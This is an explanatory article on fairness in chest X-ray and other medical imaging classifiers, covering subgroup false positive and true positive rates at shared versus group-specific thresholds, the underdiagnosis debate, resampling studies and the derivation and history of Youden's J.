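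As an illustration, Janes and colleagues compared two hearing tests for newborns, adjusting for age and sex. At an FPR of 20%, the tests detected 35% and 33% of impaired ears, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 10 percentage points in favour of one test to 6 in favour of the other. They consider sensitivity at a fixed FPR more clinically meaningful than the area under the adjusted ROC curve, because the area measures how well a test identifies the sick member of a pair, which clinicians don't have to do.

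They also show that combining groups can distort an ROC curve in either direction. In their simulation, a marker is equally accurate at two medical centres but gives higher values at one. When disease is equally common at both, the combined curve lies below each centre's own curve. When 83% of patients at the high-scoring centre have the disease and 36% at the other, the combined curve lies above it.

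The adjusted curve can hide differences between subgroups because it is an average. If 90% of the sick patients belong to group A and 10% to group C, the adjusted sensitivity at a 20% FPR is 0.79, barely below A's 0.80, even though the two groups differ by 12 points. Janes and Pepe say that the separate curves are the ones of interest when a covariate affects separation, and recommend the average especially for studies too small to estimate each curve precisely. A study of fairness should report each group's sensitivity.

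### One threshold in each of 133 models

Glocker and colleagues studied a few networks and two labels. Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether race and sex gaps take the same form across many models. They used 13 public image encoders, which are networks that convert an image into a list of numbers. Without altering the encoders, they fitted a logistic regression classifier to the numbers for each condition. This produced 117 models for chest X-rays (nine encoders for each of 13 findings), eight for malignant skin lesions and eight for glaucoma. They used 702,206 images from 10 datasets.

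Every model used one threshold for all patients, chosen to reach a sensitivity of 0.80 rather than a target FPR. Here too, the target holds only for the population as a whole, and each group has its own sensitivity and FPR.

For each model the researchers took the highest group value of AUC, TPR or FPR and subtracted the lowest. Such a gap is almost never zero, even when groups differ only by chance. To find out how large a gap chance would produce, they redrew the test patients 1,000 times, keeping all of a patient's images together, and they corrected the significance tests for the number of models. Race was available at two hospitals, with these results:

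| Race gaps in 117 chest X-ray models | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Median FPR gap (expected by chance) | 0.118 (0.038) | 0.059 (0.029) |
| Models with a significant FPR gap | 107 | 54 |
| Models with a significant TPR gap | 0 | 0 |
| Median AUC gap (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Models with a significant AUC gap | 0 | 0 |

In the typical MIMIC-CXR model, the group with the most false alarms had 12 more per 100 negative images than the group with the fewest.

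Analysing the hospitals separately made a large difference. Across all test patients, the median race gap in FPR was 0.21. Race gaps were significant in all 117 models for FPR, 70 for TPR and 40 for AUC. But every Hispanic patient and three quarters of the Black patients came from Boston, while three quarters of the Asian patients came from Stanford. One model wrongly flagged a collapsed lung in 34% of negative images from Asian patients and 11% of those from Hispanic patients, and some of that gap may well reflect differences between the hospitals.

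If a model's scores are shifted up or down between groups, the group with the lowest false positive rate (FPR) should also have the lowest true positive rate (TPR). In MIMIC-CXR, the same racial group had both the lowest FPR and the lowest TPR in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected if the two orderings were unrelated. The tendency was weaker in CheXpert, with 48 models compared with 39 expected. For sex, it was strong in both datasets, with 102 models in MIMIC-CXR and 87 in CheXpert, compared with 59 expected in each.

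The clearest case is patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR. Hispanic patients had a median FPR of 13% and a median TPR of 50%, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients. Under the same normal assumption as before, both pairs of rates lie on almost the same ROC curve, and at an FPR of 20% both groups would have a TPR of about 61%. This calculation is only a rough guide because the rates are medians over models for 13 different findings.

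The shift produced significant gaps in FPR but not in TPR, probably because of sample size. Most images lack any given finding, so the FPR estimates are based on many more images than the TPR estimates.

Lotfinia and colleagues then tried to change the result by using different encoders. They pretrained 22 of their own, some on equal numbers of images from each racial category and some on radiology reports with demographic terms removed, and also included an encoder with random weights. This added 299 models, and again none had a significant race gap in AUC at either hospital. Racially balanced pretraining did not remove the race gap in FPR. The median gap, averaged over the two hospitals, was 0.096 with balanced pretraining data, 0.092 with the public encoders and 0.093 with random weights.

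Age groups, by contrast, differed significantly within hospitals in FPR in 116 models and in AUC in 64, which suggests both group B's problem and group C's. Insurance groups also differed in both measures, but most of these gaps stopped being significant when the researchers compared patients of similar age. For skin lesions and glaucoma, they found no significant gap by skin type, race or ethnicity in any measure, although some of those groups were small.

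Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that a developer who finds a race or sex gap should examine the threshold before retraining the model. Their evidence for shifts is strong enough to justify that order, but their evidence that separation is equal is much weaker. Even before correction for multiple tests, a race gap in AUC typically had to exceed 0.082 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.065 in CheXpert to count as significant. Groups A and C have AUCs of 0.88 and 0.82, and that 0.06 gap lowers group C's sensitivity by 12 points at a 20% FPR. The study could easily have missed a gap of that size. Lotfinia and colleagues caution that a gap without statistical significance may still be real, and they did not test whether group-specific thresholds would help.

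### Should a clinic use group-specific thresholds?

The case for separate thresholds is clearest with the "No finding" label in MIMIC-CXR, where Glocker and colleagues found an FPR of 25% for Black patients. A separate threshold could lower that rate to 20%, so about 345 fewer scans with disease in the test set would be labelled healthy. But assuming normally distributed scores, the network would correctly clear 75% of Black patients' healthy scans instead of 80%, or about 195 fewer. That seems a good tradeoff in a triage system, and changing the threshold requires no retraining.

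Researchers have already proposed age-specific thresholds for PSA testing to even out false positives across age groups. A higher threshold for older men reduces false positives but also misses more cancers in the age group where cancer is more common.

In *FairREAD*, Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024) applied group-specific thresholds to CheXpert. They divided patients into eight groups by sex, race (White or non-White) and age (under 60 or not), and chose each group's threshold to make sensitivity and specificity as close to equal as possible. Averaged over four conditions, the largest gap between groups in either error rate was 0.129, compared with 0.377 when the threshold was 0.5 for everyone.

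That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the shared threshold of 0.5 was badly placed and the classifier called almost every image negative. A fair test would use a well-placed shared threshold. Gao and colleagues had also selected their training images to exaggerate the differences in prevalence between groups. Their rule does not equalise FPRs, either. Applied to groups A and C, it would give C a TPR of 0.74 and an FPR of 0.26, against 0.80 and 0.20 in A. The 12-point gap in sensitivity would become a 6-point gap in sensitivity and a 6-point gap in FPR. The largest gap would halve, although the classifier would be no better at separating positive from negative patients in C.

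Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues oppose group-specific thresholds for several practical reasons, including that thresholds for small groups are unreliable. If a hospital sets a threshold for a 20% FPR using 50 healthy patients from a group, the group's true FPR could easily be 12% or 28%. Gao and colleagues had only 31 images from Native American patients, four of them in the test set, so they merged all non-White patients into one group. Merging makes the threshold more stable, but the patients in the merged group may have little in common.

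The number of groups also grows quickly when categories are combined. Lotfinia and colleagues compared four racial groups, two sexes, four age bands and three types of insurance, one category at a time. Combining them gives 96 groups, each needing a threshold for every condition. A hospital that sets thresholds by race alone may still leave a gap between, say, older and younger Black women.

A clinic would also need to know each patient's group before it could apply the right threshold. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that race and ethnicity are partly social constructs with unclear boundaries, and that people's answers can vary with age, status or how long they have lived in a country. For MIMIC-CXR, Lotfinia and colleagues had to use the race recorded most often across a patient's admissions. A clinic would also need a rule for patients with no recorded race. This objection is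 much weaker for age, which hospitals nearly always know.

Hardt and colleagues show that separate thresholds can give groups equal TPRs as well as equal FPRs only where their ROC curves meet. Groups A and B have the same curve, so any point will do. Group A's curve lies above group C's except at the two ends, so matching them anywhere else means making the classifier worse for A. For instance, a clinic could raise A's threshold to 1.33 and flag 12% of the patients below it at random. Both groups would then have an FPR of 0.20 and a TPR of 0.68. The classifier would miss 12 more of every 100 sick patients in A, and no one in C would benefit.

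Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives developers a reason to improve the classifier for the worst-served group. That incentive may work for a lender, who loses money on bad predictions, but in medicine the patients are the ones harmed. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that it is ethical to worsen care for one group to achieve equality, particularly because some diseases are harder to detect in some groups. They acknowledge that equal FPRs alone never require randomisation, though the groups' false negative rates may then differ widely.

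Some alternatives avoid asking for a patient's race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views, which a hospital always knows. Palmer and Jenkinson instead change the training so that one threshold works better for everyone. At each training step, their method finds the groups whose scores deviate most, separately among sick and healthy patients, and penalises the network for the deviation. They report smaller gaps in error rates on two medical imaging datasets, with little effect on AUC.

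Most of these objections concern clinical use, but Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) extend them to research in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*. They studied networks that learn what healthy X-rays look like and give unusual images high scores. Because group membership is often unavailable and there are many combinations of groups, they argue that an evaluation must set one threshold on the whole dataset and then compare the groups' FPRs. But anyone comparing groups already knows who is in them, and can calculate a group-specific threshold without proposing that a hospital use it. Of the objections above, only the problem of small samples also applies to research.

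Subgroup-AUROC, the measure that Meissen and colleagues propose instead, takes a purely shared approach and can miss low sensitivity in a group. It is the chance that a random sick patient from the whole population outscores a random healthy patient from the group. If nearly everyone is in group A, the value is 0.88 for both A and C, although the classifier finds C's sick patients much less often. B has the best value, 0.92, even though the shared threshold misses 30% of its sick patients, compared with 20% of A's. Subgroup-AUROC reflects false alarms, the main concern of Meissen and colleagues, but doesn't measure how well the classifier detects the group's own sick patients. Researchers would catch both problems by reporting each group's TPR and FPR at the shared threshold, and its TPR at a common FPR.

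Even when scores are clearly shifted between groups, a clinic needs to know why before deciding whether to correct them. Hardt and colleagues describe two lenders whose data look identical. One adds or subtracts points for group membership. The other scores people only on income, which differs between the groups and directly determines who repays. Correcting the scores would remove a group-based adjustment from the first lender's system but introduce one into the second's. No test that uses only scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish the two lenders.

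## Why subgroup error rates differ at a shared threshold

A difference in prevalence alone cannot give two groups different error rates. In the first section's example, the TPR and FPR did not change when prevalence rose from 4% to 40%. Researchers still often name prevalence as a cause of the gaps in chest X-ray studies.

Prevalence does not affect subgroup error rates at a shared threshold if sick patients have the same distribution of scores in every group, and healthy patients do too. This assumption fails if the network detects a patient's age or race from the image, if one group's sick patients have milder or different diseases, or if the labels are wrong more often in one group. Prevalence can affect the error rates in each of these cases.

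### When a network can tell the groups apart

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out when to expect equal error rates. Suppose that disease affects how an image looks, and that two groups differ only in how common the disease is. A network that uses only the image then has the same TPR and FPR in both groups, however accurate it is. If the network also uses group membership, these rates may differ between the groups, even if its predictions are the best possible.

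A network can identify a patient's group from the image alone. Glocker and colleagues trained a network to recognise race from CheXpert images, and it had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.97. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the group can be predicted this accurately from images, the best predictor that uses only images behaves much like one that is also given the group.

The effect on error rates can be shown with group A from the earlier examples, which has a prevalence of 40%, and a smaller group E, which has a prevalence of 20%. The visible evidence of disease has the same distribution in both groups, with a mean of 0 in healthy patients, a mean of 1.68 in sick patients, and an SD of 1 in each. Evidence of 0.84, halfway between the means, is equally likely in healthy and sick patients, so a well-calibrated network that knows the patient's group predicts a 40% chance of disease in A and a 20% chance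 in E. If the shared threshold is a predicted chance of 40%, a patient in E needs evidence of at least 1.42 to reach it.

| | Prevalence | Evidence needed for a flag | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Group E | 20% | 1.42 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The network misses twice as many of every 100 sick patients in E, although their disease is just as visible. This is a score shift like group B's, and it occurs because the network has correctly learned that the disease is rarer in E. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, giving a model the patient's group usually improved its predictions overall, but often raised sensitivity and lowered specificity, or the reverse.

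The network may be using a characteristic other than race, such as age. Black patients in CheXpert are on average 5 to 8 years younger than Asian and White patients, so a network that lowers its disease scores for patients who look young will also lower Black patients' scores on average.

### Different patients under the same label

"Has an effusion" covers everything from a trace of fluid to a lung that is mostly obscured. Suppose a classifier finds 95% of large effusions and 60% of small ones, regardless of the patient's subgroup. Its sensitivity is 81% in a subgroup where 60% of effusions are large, but 74% in one where 40% are large. Epidemiologists call this a spectrum effect.

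*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "presentation disparities" for differences in how the same disease appears across groups. These can arise from referral practices. If doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors in another, the first region's patients have more advanced disease by the time of the scan. The differences can also be biological. Breast cancer, for instance, appears differently in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. The paper warns that where such disparities exist, a disease may not be equally detectable in every group.

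For the "No finding" label, the sick patients include everyone with any of a dozen conditions, so the spectrum depends partly on how common each condition is. By Glocker and colleagues' counts for the MIMIC-CXR test set, 38% of White patients' scans with disease show an effusion, compared with 26% of Black patients'. This difference matters because effusions seem relatively hard to overlook. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their networks wrongly cleared were less likely than other sick patients to have an effusion, and more likely to have a lung lesion.

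If a network wrongly labeled 10% of scans with an effusion and 25% of scans with other diseases as "No finding", regardless of race, its FPR for that label would be 19% for White patients and 21% for Black patients. The rates would differ because effusions make up a smaller share of the Black patients' diseased scans. The actual rates were 19% and 25%, so the difference in disease mix could account for some of the gap but probably not all of it.

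A subgroup's false positive rate also depends on which other diseases its patients without an effusion have, since some of those diseases may look like an effusion. In the MIMIC-CXR test set, 43% of Black patients' scans without an effusion carry the "No finding" label, compared with 39% of White patients'. That may be one reason the network produces fewer false positives for effusion in Black patients.

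*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) groups patients by pre-test probability, the chance of a condition estimated before anyone looks at the image, rather than by demographic group. Performance in detecting an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs differed considerably between patients with low and high pre-test probability, but differed little for atelectasis (partial lung collapse). Groups that doctors X-ray for different reasons could therefore have different error rates for some conditions and similar rates for others.

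### Labels that are wrong more often in one group

Suppose a group has 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, but doctors missed the disease in 20 of the sick patients, so the dataset labels those 20 "No finding". Two networks each classify 80 of the 100 healthy patients as healthy, along with 16 of the 80 sick patients whom doctors diagnosed correctly. They differ only on the 20 missed patients, whom one network classifies as healthy and the other as sick.

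| | Repeats the doctors' mistakes | Recognises the overlooked patients |
|---|---|---|
| Measured FPR for "No finding" | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Measured TPR for "No finding" | 100 of 120 (83%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |
| Sick patients actually called healthy | 36 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

Measured against the dataset's labels, the better network has the same FPR as the other network but a lower TPR. Researchers using these labels would choose the network that misses more than twice as many sick patients.

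Labelling mistakes can also create a gap, even when they are equally common in every group. Suppose the labeller wrongly marks 10% of healthy patients as sick, and the network predicts "No finding" for 80% of truly healthy patients and 20% of truly sick ones. The measured FPR for "No finding" is then 24% in a group where 40% of patients are healthy and 21% in a group where 20% are healthy. The rate is higher in the first group because more of the patients labelled sick are actually healthy, and the study counts a false positive each time the network correctly predicts "No finding" for one of them.

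### The underdiagnosis study

The best-known evidence of such gaps comes from Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who trained DenseNet-121 networks on four collections of X-rays: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a combination of all three, which had 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They trained each network five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. They applied one threshold, chosen to maximise F1, to all patients, and defined the underdiagnosis rate as the FPR for "No finding".

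On MIMIC-CXR, the networks most often gave a false all-clear to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had an even higher rate of false all-clears. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates on CheXpert and on the combined data. On the NIH images, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but the test set had only 37 "No finding" images from patients over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses it is studying.

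Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues then compared the FPR with the false negative rate (FNR), which for this label is the share of healthy patients whom the network does not label as healthy. Groups with a high FPR tended to have a low FNR. If the networks were simply less accurate for some groups, both rates should rise together, so the researchers conclude that the networks selectively underdiagnose these patients. They suggest that the networks may be amplifying a bias among doctors, who are known to underdiagnose some of the same groups.

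The inverse relation is good evidence of a score shift, but it doesn't show why the affected groups' scores for "No finding" are higher. Biased labels could raise them, as could a younger population or a network that has correctly learned which patients tend to be healthy.

### The objection and the reply

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the study could not separate these causes. They distinguish three ways in which the data may differ between groups:

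- Population shift is a difference in the make-up of the groups, such as their size or age.
- Prevalence shift is a difference in how common each disease is.
- Annotation shift is a difference in how patients are labelled, for example because doctors miss more disease in one group.

The first two are clearly present in CheXpert, where "No finding" applies to 7% of White, 9% of Asian and 9% of Black women over 40, and to 15%, 14% and 21% of those under 40. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that a single threshold should be expected to give unequal error rates under these conditions, and that developers can correct for them by resampling or reweighting the data or by adjusting thresholds. Annotation shift is harder to correct because similar images are labeled differently in different groups. The main remedy is to relabel the images.

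Their other argument is that any bias in the training labels is also in the test labels, because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each dataset at random. A network that had learned the bias might therefore appear fair, or a fair network biased, much as in the table above. A high FPR is evidence of underdiagnosis only if the test labels are trustworthy. But the training labels come from the same source, and if they are trustworthy too, the network could not have learned to underdiagnose from them.

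This is a serious problem for the claim that the networks copied doctors' bias, but less of one for the claim that they give more false all-clears to some groups. In the table, the fair network looks bad because its TPR for "No finding" is low. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues instead found a high TPR and a high FPR in the affected groups, so overlooked disease in the labels cannot make a fair network produce their pattern in this way. Overlooked disease could even mean that they underestimated the harm, since patients missed by both the doctor and the network do not count as errors.

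In a second comment in the same journal, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argued for adjusting for confounders, meaning other characteristics that differ between the groups and may explain the gaps. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both comments in 2022. Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis*, a news item in the trade magazine *The Pathologist*, that they accepted several points, including those about prevalence shift, the difficulty of training on biased data and the automatic labelling of reports. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before using such systems in clinics.

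In the original study, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that equal underdiagnosis rates across age, sex and race are desirable even where disease prevalence differs between groups, because a group whose illnesses the classifier misses more often is worse off whatever the reason. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences for patients could be equally harmful, but reply that researchers who don't know the cause may miss the right remedy. Both points seem correct. If the labels are wrong, for example, a hospital that adjusts its threshold will be adjusting it towards the wrong target.

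### Matching the groups by resampling

Glocker and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the objection, tested how much of the gap comes from the make-up of the groups. They resampled each test set with replacement so that White, Asian and Black patients matched in number, age and disease prevalence, then compared the error rates with those on the original test set. They used the same two DenseNet-121 networks throughout.

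| | Original: White | Original: Black | Resampled: White | Resampled: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No finding** | | | | |
| CheXpert FPR | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CheXpert TPR | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| MIMIC-CXR FPR | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| MIMIC-CXR TPR | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| **Pleural effusion** | | | | |
| CheXpert FPR | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| CheXpert TPR | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
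| MIMIC-CXR FPR | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| MIMIC-CXR TPR | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

For "No finding", most of the gap disappeared. Black patients' FPR fell from 0.23 to 0.20 on CheXpert and from 0.25 to 0.21 on MIMIC-CXR. Age matching is the most likely explanation, because the network tends to give younger patients' X-rays higher scores for "No finding", and Black patients in these datasets are younger. Resampling may also have changed the mix of diseases among sick patients. Matching prevalence cannot have reduced the gap directly, because prevalence alone affects neither rate.

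After resampling, the gap in sensitivity for effusion was still about 6 points on CheXpert and 5 on MIMIC-CXR. The three groups' FPRs on the resampled set again average 0.20, which suggests that Glocker and colleagues reset the threshold for that set. So the rise in Black patients' FPR on CheXpert, from 0.16 to 0.18, may partly reflect a lower threshold.

They conclude that the CheXpert network is actually worse at detecting effusions in Black patients. After resampling, its AUC was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients. If scores are normal with equal SDs, as in the previous section, these AUCs imply sensitivities of about 0.73 and 0.77 at a 20% FPR. Roughly two thirds of the 6-point gap therefore looks like poorer separation, and the rest like a score shift. A second network, ResNet-34, gives more direct evidence. On the resampled CheXpert data, its FPRs were nearly equal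 (0.20 for Black patients and 0.21 for White patients), but its sensitivities were 0.68 and 0.77. On MIMIC-CXR, by contrast, the DenseNet's AUC after resampling was slightly higher for Black patients (0.90 against 0.89), which points to a score shift alone.

Both CheXpert results come from the same 879 Black patients in the test set, and resampling only reuses their scans. The second network's result therefore shows that the finding doesn't depend on one architecture, but it doesn't show that the finding would hold for other patients.

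### Swapping the training sets

If the differences in a network's error rates between subgroups come from its training data, training it on different data might change them. Glocker and colleagues therefore tested each network on the other hospital's patients.

| Black patients' rates (White patients' in brackets) | Trained at the same hospital | Trained at the other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert: FPR, no finding | 0.23 (0.20) | 0.23 (0.20) |
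| CheXpert: TPR, effusion | 0.71 (0.77) | 0.69 (0.74) |
| MIMIC-CXR: FPR, no finding | 0.25 (0.19) | 0.25 (0.19) |
| MIMIC-CXR: TPR, effusion | 0.79 (0.84) | 0.75 (0.82) |

The gaps hardly changed. Glocker and colleagues take this as a sign that the gaps come from the make-up of the test sets, not bias in the networks.

Similarities between the two training sets weaken that inference. In both, Black patients are younger than White patients, more often have the "No finding" label and less often have an effusion (33% against 41% of scans at Stanford, and 16% against 27% at Boston). Both sets of labels also come from the same program. A network trained on either hospital's data could have learned the same association and applied it at the other hospital.

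A rough calculation shows that such an association could be large enough to matter. It starts from the White patients' rates for effusion on the original test sets and assumes that a calibrated network can identify each patient's race and fully adjusts for the difference in prevalence, as in the example of group E. On CheXpert, Black patients would then have an FPR of 0.15 and a TPR of 0.70, close to the observed 0.16 and 0.71. On MIMIC-CXR, they would have an FPR of 0.12 and a TPR of 0.73, a bigger shift from the White patients' rates than the observed 0.15 and 0.79. Resampling the test set would not remove such a shift, because it does not change what the network learned in training.

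The agreement on CheXpert may be a coincidence, and Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their networks use race. They froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its features, which gave an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80. Features from a network trained only on everyday photographs gave 0.77 to 0.79, so race can be recoverable from a network's features even if the network doesn't use it in its predictions. When they trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together, the features that best distinguished races were largely separate from those that distinguished sick from healthy patients.

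Even so, the distribution of effusion scores on CheXpert differed significantly between Black patients and both other groups, and Glocker and colleagues caution that their visual checks could miss weak associations. Retraining a network on data in which effusion is equally common in each racial group at each age would be a better test. If the gap for Black patients persisted, learned prevalence would not explain it.

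### What resampling leaves uncorrected

Resampling can match groups only on recorded characteristics. Neither dataset's labels include effusion size, so the Black and White patients in the resampled sets may still differ in severity. Glocker and colleagues also point out that resampling doesn't correct wrong labels. They suggest that systematic misdiagnosis of some groups may contribute to the remaining gaps and would require careful relabelling to correct.

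Matching can also account for a gap that still harms patients. Suppose a network is poor at recognising disease in young people because it saw few of them in training. Matching on age would remove a racial gap caused by this weakness, but the hospital's Black patients would still receive more false all-clears because they are younger. Pfohl and colleagues make a similar point about their method, which reweights the whole population to match a group on a chosen characteristic and then compares the error rates of the two. If the rates agree, that characteristic accounts for the gap, but the model may still fit the data badly. They recommend reporting these comparisons alongside the ordinary subgroup results and choosing the characteristics from knowledge of how the data arose.

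A hospital needs knowledge from outside the dataset to decide whether a network should use an association between a patient characteristic and a disease. Jones and colleagues show this with pairs of cases that look the same in the data. Age is associated with Alzheimer's disease because older people are at higher risk, and a network should use that association. Race may be associated with skin cancer in a clinic's records only because some groups have less access to the clinic, and a network that learned this association would make errors wherever access was more equal.

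### Later evidence on causes

Work from 2025 and 2026 has tested some of these explanations more directly. Age and X-ray view do not seem to fully explain racial gaps in FPR. Lotfinia and colleagues still found significant gaps in 88 of 117 models when they compared patients in the same age band who were imaged at the same hospital with the same view.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) looked for signs of label noise in CheXpert by measuring how often individual radiologists disagreed with the majority. Disagreement was generally low and similar across groups, with a somewhat larger difference by age, and the study concludes that label noise is probably not a major cause of the gaps. But this test can't detect errors that radiologists share, as would happen if they all tended to overlook the same subtle disease in one group. It also doesn't show whether a program extracts labels equally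 well from every group's reports.

Another possible cause is having too few training examples from a group. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a DenseNet-161 did better for men than for women on every dataset it examined, and best for patients aged 40 to 64. The study links this to the number of training images from each group. The pattern fits that explanation, but age groups also differ in which diseases they have and how advanced they are. For race, the earlier experiment by Lotfinia and colleagues counts against the explanation, since pretraining on equal numbers from each racial category left the FPR gap about the same.

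Demographic groups may also be too broad to reveal the differences that matter most. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) trained a network to detect an enlarged heart on 178,684 images from CheXpert Plus. Performance differed only slightly between groups defined by patient records, such as age or sex, and prevalence in those groups ranged from 10% to 24%. An algorithm that searched for subgroups using the network's predictions and internal features found some with prevalences ranging from 8% to 61%. Part of that range is expected, because sorting patients by a network's predictions largely sorts them by whether they have the disease. Still, the disease can look very different on X-rays of patients of the same race, sex and age, and comparing demographic averages will miss much of that variation.

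An enlarged heart would also be a useful condition for testing whether networks learn each group's prevalence. In CheXpert, *From Detection to Mitigation* reports it in 18.3% of Black patients, 12.9% of Asian patients and 11.5% of White patients, the reverse of the pattern for effusion. If networks adjust their scores to each group's prevalence, Black patients should have a higher FPR and TPR than White patients for an enlarged heart, and lower ones for an effusion. If Black patients' scores are lower for both conditions, the cause is more likely something that affects all their images, such as their age or how the X-rays were taken.

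## How Youden's J combines sensitivity and specificity

Comparing groups by TPR and FPR takes two numbers for each group. Youden's J reduces them to one:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = TPR − FPR.

The classifier in the first section flagged 85% of the patients with an effusion and 20% of those without, so its J is 0.65.

### What J measures

A classifier that makes no mistakes has a J of 1. One that flags the same share of sick and healthy patients, as it would by guessing, has a J of 0. J can be as low as −1. A negative J means that the classifier flags a larger share of healthy patients than of sick ones, so reversing its answers would make J positive.

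On an ROC plot, J is the height of the operating point above the diagonal. At an FPR of 0.20, the diagonal is at 0.20 and the example classifier's point is at 0.85, so J is 0.65. Moving parallel to the diagonal leaves J unchanged, so a classifier with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.05 also has a J of 0.65. Balanced accuracy (BA), the average of sensitivity and specificity, carries the same information, because J = 2 × BA − 1. In the example, BA is 0.825.

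*New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* (Linn and Grunau, 2006) describes how Youden also arrived at J as an average. Among sick patients, the share found minus the share missed is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. Among healthy patients, the share correctly left alone minus the share wrongly flagged is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. J is the average of the two, 0.65. Both groups count equally in this average, however many patients there are in each.

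J therefore does not depend on prevalence, as long as the TPR and FPR stay the same. Linn and Grunau propose a measure that does, the sum of the positive and negative predictive values minus one. For a textbook test for coronary disease with a J of about 0.51, this measure is 0.24 at a prevalence of 5%, 0.56 at 50% and 0.19 at 90%. It reflects how much a result adds to what a doctor could already guess from the prevalence, so it suits a doctor with a particular kind of patient better than a researcher comparing tests across populations.

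### From tornado forecasts to medical tests

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published the formula in 1884, before it was named after Youden, in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. Scientists were then arguing over tornado forecasts. A forecaster named Finley had claimed that more than 97% of his predictions were right, but tornadoes are so rare that someone who never predicted one would also be right nearly every time. That person would have a TPR and an FPR of 0, and so a J of 0.

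CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, reports a J of 0.52 for Finley's 2,803 tornado forecasts on its page *Finley Tornados*. It also notes that J approaches the hit rate, or sensitivity, when events are rare. Forecasters of rare events raise few false alarms compared with the number of uneventful days, so the FPR subtracted from sensitivity is small. The same happens in any screening programme with a strict threshold. For example, at an FPR of 2%, J is sensitivity minus 0.02.

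Three years before Youden's paper, Berkson (1947) argued in *Cost-utility as a measure of the efficiency of a test* that evaluating a test requires two numbers, its sensitivity (which he called its utility) and its yield of false positives (its cost). He also derived a single index, the mean cost rating, but for tests with normally distributed scores.

W. J. Youden proposed J as a rating for diagnostic tests in the journal *Cancer* in 1950. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) quotes two of Youden's claims, that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives" and that it does not depend on the relative numbers of sick and healthy people. Both claims can hold only if half of the patients are sick, as the section on costs below explains. Smits also cites early criticism of the index in letters that Greenhouse, Cornfield and Homburger wrote to *Cancer*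 later in 1950.

Youden does not seem to have thought the two errors equally harmful in practice. Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, report that he considered false negatives a particular problem when delayed treatment can change the course of a disease, and that he thought false positives use up resources that sick people need.

### J as a summary and J as a rule

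Some researchers choose a threshold without using J and then report J at that threshold, as Glocker and colleagues did in their study of foundation models. Their classifiers all had the same overall FPR, so ranking them by J was the same as ranking them by sensitivity. But FPR can still differ between subgroups, so a subgroup gap in J can reflect differences in both sensitivity and FPR.

J leaves out information that a doctor needs. Silveira and colleagues compare a test with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.80 to one with these figures reversed. Both have a J of 0.78. For a patient with a 50% chance of disease, a negative result lowers the chance to 2.4% with the first test but only to 16.9% with the second. A positive result raises it to 83.1% with the first and 97.6% with the second. The first test is therefore better for ruling out disease, and the second is better for confirming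 it.

Other researchers calculate J at every threshold and choose the one where it is highest. Used this way, J determines which patients the classifier will flag, as well as describing the classifier.

To find where J is highest, write the ROC curve as TPR = R(x), where x is the FPR. Then

J(x) = R(x) − x, and J′(x) = R′(x) − 1.

J is highest where the ROC curve's slope, R′(x), falls to 1. Lowering the threshold flags a larger additional share of the sick than of the healthy to the left of that point, and the reverse to the right. ROC curves from real data are made of steps, so software picks the step furthest above the diagonal. On a small sample, the J it finds tends to be too high.

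The slope of the ROC curve at any threshold equals the density of sick patients' scores divided by the density of healthy patients' scores. A slope of 1 means that the score is equally common in both groups, so a patient with that score is as likely to be sick as the average patient. If the scores are well-calibrated probabilities, maximising J therefore means flagging everyone whose chance of disease is above average. Where 1% of people have a disease, that includes someone with a 2% chance.

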